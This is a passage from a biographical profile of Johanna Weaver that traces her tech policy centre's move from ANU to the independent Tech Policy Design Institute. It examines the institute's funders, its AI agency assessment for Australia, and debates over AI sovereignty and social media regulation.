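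Weaver sent the findings to the Treasury in the Tech Policy Design Centre's *Submission to Digital Platforms* (2023), a response to a consultation on regulating large online platforms. According to *Chapter 10* of an Australian Senate committee report, the software industry group BSA recommended that the government consider the model. Bennett Moses, who had peer-reviewed the second report, sent both reports to the New South Wales inquiry in April 2024.

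### Permanent for less than a year

On 7 February 2024 ANU made the centre permanent and gave it a home in the College of Law. The university cited strong demand from government and industry. A new advisory board of nine met for the first time that day. Besides Pounder and Sims, its members were:

- Tobias Feakin, the former ambassador for whom Weaver had worked at DFAT;
- Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety;
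- Elanor Huntington of CSIRO, the national science agency;
- David Masters, head of policy at the software company Atlassian;
- Rory Medcalf, head of ANU's National Security College;
- Brett Solomon of Access Now, a digital rights group;
- Anthony Connolly, dean of the College of Law.

The centre also planned to teach technology policy. Weaver told Women Love Tech, an online magazine, that most people in the field had entered it indirectly, as she had, because nobody in Australia taught it. A pilot course would start in April 2024, with four short professional modules that year, four the next and perhaps a master's degree later. She wanted public servants, technology companies' government relations staff and engineers to study together. In one exercise, students would play government or industry in a dispute over misinformation policy. She preferred to teach general ways of analysing a problem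 because specific rules would soon be out of date.

ANU's financial problems disrupted these plans. In October 2024 the university announced that it might cut up to 600 jobs. It faced a A$250 million operating deficit, which Capital Brief's *ANU axes tech policy centre as financial troubles bite* attributed to years of mismanagement and to the loss of international students' fees during the pandemic. Late that year ANU told the centre's staff that the centre would close at the end of the month.

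The centre had raised outside money, including Microsoft's sponsorship and, in 2024, an agreement with auDA to run a technology showcase. But it had started as a strategic initiative of the university, and Brookes's *Funding cuts rip through ANU innovation initiatives* listed it among those hit by a A$55 million cut to innovation funding. Although the centre had gained permanent status, the university could apparently still withdraw its budget.

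Weaver told Capital Brief that the closure was the "end of a chapter" and that the work would continue outside the university. A gentler account had appeared by January 2025 in Information Age's *Government and tech leaders back new think tank*, which described the successor institute as having been "spun out" of ANU after three years of incubation. The Australian Computer Society, which publishes Information Age, had a reason to prefer that account because it was one of the institute's founding contributors.

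The press accounts of a cut explain the departure better than "incubation" does. A university preparing an organisation for independence does not usually make it permanent, appoint a board and plan two years of courses ten months before it leaves. "Incubation" does fit what Weaver kept, since Feakin, Pounder and Masters all moved from the old advisory board to the new institute's board.

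## Running an independent institute and its work on AI, from 2025

In January 2025, soon after ANU closed the TPDC, Weaver launched TPDi in Canberra with Zoe Jay Hawkins, a former government adviser, and Sunita Kumar, an entrepreneur. According to *Zoe Hawkins*, a profile on the OECD's AI site, Hawkins had also led digital policy initiatives for Amazon, which became one of the institute's funders. Startup Daily called Weaver the chief executive, but by October 2025 she was appearing before parliament as executive director, which is probably the same job.

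Information Age named eight people as the institute's board members or special advisers, six of whom had sat on the old centre's advisory board at ANU. The two newcomers were Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who exposed the company's internal research. Two of the eight, Masters at Atlassian and Inman Grant as eSafety Commissioner, held jobs that the institute's work could affect. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) agreed to support professional courses for people who make tech policy, which gave Weaver a second chance at the teaching she had planned at the university.

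### Who pays

TPDi raises its money through a pool called the Tech Policy Design Fund. Press reports of the launch named nine contributors: the federal finance and industry departments, six companies (Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Atlassian, Microsoft and Salesforce) and ACS. Nearly all of them have a stake in the policies the institute studies.

Weaver told Startup Daily that having a mix of funders protects the institute because no single group can capture it. She had good reason to want several funders after what had happened at ANU. TPDi could probably continue if Microsoft withdrew its funding, and its staff are freer to annoy Microsoft than they would be if the company paid for everything.

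But the argument holds only if the funders want different things. When the companies want the same thing, as they have on AI regulation, six of them offer little more protection than one. According to *Australia’s new AI rules protect data centres, not citizens*, on the opinion site Pearls and Irritations, the industry group DIGI, which represents Microsoft and Apple among others, argued publicly that existing rules were sufficient. The Tech Council, whose chair co-founded Atlassian, had made the same case to the government in May 2025. Weaver also spoke of support from philanthropy and charities, but none of the nine contributors was a philanthropic foundation or a consumer group. She promised the full list of founding members for 10 February.

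To judge whether the model works, an outsider would need to know what share of the budget each funder provides, whether funders can choose topics or see drafts, and what a board member does when a project involves their employer. The launch reports name the funders but don't cover any of these points. Other organisations disclose more. *Our Funders*, from the American think tank New America, groups donors into dollar bands and shows that Apple and Meta were each in the $50,000 to $99,999 band. The University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, which started with a gift from Microsoft, refuses corporate research money that comes with conditions.

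The Fund held a launch event in Sydney, in a building belonging to Salesforce. The main speaker was Tim Ayres, who had become industry minister in May 2025 and whose department was a contributor. In *Speech at Tech Policy Design Institute Fund launch*, Ayres said that Australia "must lean in hard" to AI, and welcomed the institute as a source of evidence for people to argue with. Think tanks often hold events like this, but the institute would soon grade his government's AI plan, so its published work is a better test of its independence than the launch.

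### From AI sovereignty to AI agency

Governments tend to cite home-grown models, public computing facilities and locally hosted cloud services as proof of "AI sovereignty", according to *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on the subject. TPDi's largest project set out to define that term for Australia but ended up proposing another, "AI agency". A draft discussion paper, summarised in ACS's *From AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (November 2025), defined AI agency as a nation's capacity to maintain access, control, choice and leverage across all parts of the AI ecosystem.

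The accompanying AI Agency Tool divides that ecosystem into six layers: infrastructure and resources, data, models and applications, innovation and adoption, skills, and governance. Each layer contains many separate capabilities. Hodgman, Lehdonvirta and Page, in *Expanding AI sovereignty to AI agency*, the final report of June 2026, describe a method with four steps for each capability:

1. Assess how mature it is in the country now.
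2. Place it on a sovereignty spectrum covering access, control, choice and leverage. Roughly, can the country get the capability at all, run it at home, change suppliers, and make others depend on it?
3. Consider how scarce it is worldwide.
4. Combine these judgments into an agency score, and use the scores to decide what to act on first.

The institute rated critical minerals "very high". News reports give only that final rating, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Australia has a large mining industry, so maturity is high. Australia controls the deposits and other countries want the minerals, which puts critical minerals near the leverage end of the spectrum. Few countries could replace Australia as a supplier, so scarcity raises the score further.

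The example also shows how much a score depends on where assessors draw a capability's boundaries. An assessor who rates mining and one who rates processing could follow the same four steps and reach different scores. Chipmakers need processed minerals, and much of the processing happens in China. Two months later, Hannah Merchant, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, concluded in *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (2026) that critical minerals do not yet give Australia the leverage it needs. She wants the government to enable a second phase of its project at Pinjarra in Western Australia to produce gallium, a metal used in some chips, so that the country can become a main supplier outside China.

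### What 250 experts found

The draft listed 101 capabilities and invited comments until 15 December 2025. The Tech Policy Design Institute (TPDi) feedback form, *Have Your Say*, asked people to address one capability at a time. In January, Rebecca Razavi presented the work at the University of Oxford, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *From AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2026) describes it as research conducted with TPDi and the university's researchers. TPDi had promised the final version for early 2026, but it came out in June, with 103 capabilities and input from more than 250 experts.

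Australia had very high agency in eight capabilities, high agency in 58 and low agency in two, with the other 35 presumably in between. Salivio (2026), in *Australia has high AI agency in eight capabilities*, lists the eight with very high agency as critical minerals, computer vision models, international influence, and five kinds of data (medical, geospatial, demographic, infrastructure, and environment and resources). The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 made significant commitments to only two, geospatial data and international influence. TPDi recommended more investment or better coordination for the other six.

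Hawkins said the results showed that the country was "in a stronger position than we give ourselves credit for". That may be true, but the number of top ratings is weak evidence for it. Five of the eight are for data, so Australia would have had only four if the tool had treated data as one capability. The count also gives every capability equal weight, although a shortage of advanced chips would hold the country back far more than a shortage of demographic data. The total would be more informative if compared with results from the same exercise for Canada or South Korea.

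The institute also found that Australia's AI maturity was mostly still "emerging", even though it rated agency high or very high in 66 of 103 capabilities. The two scores can differ because agency includes more than present skill. A country may do something poorly today and still have good options, for instance if it can buy from several friendly suppliers. *Who Can Change Course?* warns that a single sovereignty score hides differences between kinds of control, and that warning applies here. TPDi avoided giving the whole country one number, but it did combine several judgments within each capability.

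Expert ratings are still useful. The draft had found limited or no evidence on several capabilities, and people who work in a field often know things that nobody has published. Once the ratings are published, others can dispute each one. But the experts could not establish how the assets would perform in a real negotiation. Hawkins suggested using minerals to secure advanced chips, much as the prime minister had used gas reserves to secure diesel. The ratings cannot show whether the other side would accept such a deal.

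The funders' interests matter here too. ACS helped to pay for the project, contributed expert review and had representatives in the peer review process. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *Research reveals Australia's AI advantages are overlooked*, the institute found that every significant commitment in the National AI Plan matched the evidence. The government that produced the plan helps to fund TPDi. The "genuine strengths" that the plan built on included data centres and public cloud, which Amazon and Microsoft sell. There is no sign that any funder influenced a rating. The institute also listed regulatory oversight and public-interest computing among Australia's critical gaps, findings that neither the government nor the cloud companies had much reason to request. Readers could judge any influence more easily if the amount each funder contributed were public.

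Weaver should get only limited credit for the research. The report's catalogue entry lists Meredith Hodgman, the institute's head of strategy, with Vili Lehdonvirta and Mercedes Page. APO's *Rebecca Razavi*, in the same catalogue, also links Razavi to the report, and press coverage names Hawkins as lead author. None of these lists includes Weaver. She ran the organisation that produced the report and was one of its two main public voices.

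### The "false binary"

In her statement for the June release, she said the argument over AI sovereignty had become stuck on "a choice between complete self-sufficiency and complete dependence". She called this a false binary because every country relies on others somewhere in the supply chain.

Few specialists would disagree. Chatham House, the British think tank, concluded that even the United States and China cannot be fully self-sufficient in AI. But hardly anyone in the Australian debate is asking for full self-sufficiency. The AI researcher Toby Walsh thinks it would be a mistake for the country not to maintain its own AI infrastructure and talent, according to Information Age's *AI expert Toby Walsh slams govt for not regulating harms*. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said in the same period that Australians "cannot sit back and lease someone else's brainpower".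 Another proposal would have the government spend A$4.5 to 5 billion over five years on its own "AI factories". The disagreement is about how much to build, and rejecting the two extremes does not settle it. The tool is more useful here than the slogan, because people using it at least have to go through the capabilities one by one.

Merchant's challenge is harder to answer, partly because she accepts Weaver's premise. She thinks Australia cannot become self-sufficient by building its own AI, and that A$5 billion would buy models well behind the best. But she thinks Australia's most important dependence is on American companies, because only they make the most capable models it can realistically use. Australians mostly use these models remotely, so the supplier can cut them off. In June 2026 the US government issued a directive suspending foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models,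 Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by suspending access for everyone. The news broke as TPDi was publishing its assessment.

Data centres in Australia do not solve this problem. Merchant points out that the government's own AI platform runs on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, and that Amazon will operate the A$2 billion system for top-secret material. She would make guaranteed access to the best models the central aim of Australia's AI strategy, and negotiate for it with the US government and the companies.

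The two positions are compatible in principle, because TPDi also advises against trying to build frontier models and wants Australia to bargain with what it has. They differ over what should come first, and the June directive supports Merchant's priorities. Losing access to the best models could do serious damage even if all 66 favourable ratings were correct.

### Australia as a middle power

Weaver has more confidence than some of her critics in what a mid-sized country can achieve abroad, which is natural for someone who had watched small and mid-sized delegations change UN texts. She and Hawkins called for Australia to lead in shaping both the changing global order and the technologies beneath it in "System update: An Australian-led new deal for tech", published in August 2025 in Australian Foreign Affairs' *Tech Wars* (2025). She discussed the same theme in March 2026 on the podcast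 of Australian technology journalist Stilgherrian (2026).

It also resembles the institute's very high rating for "international influence and norm-shaping". The Lowy Institute's *Australia bets old laws manage new AI risks* argues instead that Australia risks becoming a "policy-taker" in AI, because it depends on other countries for computing power, models and safety standards. An earlier case supports this view. In 2024 Inman Grant tried to make Elon Musk's platform X remove footage of a stabbing in a Sydney church, but she dropped the court case after several setbacks. Australia may well have a strong voice when governments write principles, as Weaver's career suggests, but much less power over a foreign company that refuses to cooperate, and the institute's single rating for international influence covers both.

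### Regulation and trust

In spring 2026 TPDi published a report on Australians' attitudes to AI. In a statement carried by CFOtech Australia, Weaver concluded from the report that AI regulation "isn't red tape, it's the foundation for trust and adoption". She said adoption would in turn deliver the promised productivity gains.

This developed her argument at ANU that good rules reward innovation. The new version relies on public opinion, which is better than no evidence, but people who tell researchers they want rules before they trust AI may use it anyway, because their employer expects it or because it saves them time. To show that regulation raises adoption, someone would have to compare places or industries before and after new rules. The companies' reply, that existing law already covers most harms and that extra rules add costs, needs the same kind of test.

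Her position is partly reassuring about independence. She argued for regulation after DIGI and the Tech Council had argued that no more was needed. But a company selling AI could accept her argument, because she said regulation would bring it more customers.

In his speech *Australian's attitudes to AI, trust and regulation*, Charlton thanked "Zoe and Johanna" for research that helped ministers decide difficult questions. According to MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026), he said in the speech, given in early May, that there was no single AI regulator because AI would reach every part of the economy. The new AI Safety Institute would identify risks and existing agencies would deal with them. Weaver and O'Connor had recommended a similar approach for technology in general in 2022. Ministers have since moved further towards binding rules, announcing mandatory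 standards for AI in July. In *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), Baker McKenzie expects the supporting legislation to reach parliament in early 2027.

### The age limit and the duty of care

In late 2024 parliament passed a law to keep children under 16 off social media platforms. TPDi covered the law in *Australia vs Social Media*, a five-part series on Weaver's podcast. Listeners needed to know that Inman Grant, whose office enforces the age limit, was one of the institute's advisers.

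Weaver gave her own view to a Senate committee on 13 October 2025, two months before the limit took effect. She acknowledged that Australia was making positive changes but worried that people would treat the new measures as "job done", according to the Parliament of Australia's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*. She wanted urgent reforms to continue on privacy, competition and a digital duty of care.

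A duty of care would make platforms legally responsible for preventing harm. At present, a regulator mostly reacts to particular pieces of material. The duty would require a company to look for risks in its platform's design, such as a feed that keeps recommending extreme dieting videos to a teenager, and reduce them before anyone complains. The duty would cover adults as well as children and would not require the platform to know anyone's age. The government had promised such a law in 2024.

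Tim Levy, who runs the online safety company Qoria, told the same committee that safety should start with the device, because parents cannot rely on global platforms. He said that Google, Apple and Microsoft gave developers of business software access to strong safety controls but withheld it from developers of family apps. Levy's company would gain from a change, but his complaint is specific enough to check. Weaver agreed that systemic reform should remove barriers to protection on the device and make different companies' tools work together. Apple and Microsoft both fund her institute, so this is the clearest public example of her supporting a change that could disadvantage her funders.

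The committee went further than Weaver and recommended delaying the age limit until June 2026, partly because children might move to less controlled services or watch videos while logged out, without the protections of a teenager's account. It also recommended a duty of care. The limit still began in December 2025, and by the end of March 2026 Meta, TikTok and Google were under investigation over suspected breaches.

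Supporters of the age limit can fairly say that it gives the regulator a simple test, which is whether a child under 16 has an account. Under a duty of care, the regulator must judge whether a company has done enough, and the company holds most of the evidence. Carah, Weatherall and Angus (2026) raised this problem on 1 July in *Australia wants a ‘digital duty of care’*, asking how anyone would check what the platforms were doing. Weaver's proposal covers more of the harm than an age limit can, but it will need inspectors who have access to the platforms' data and know how to interpret it.
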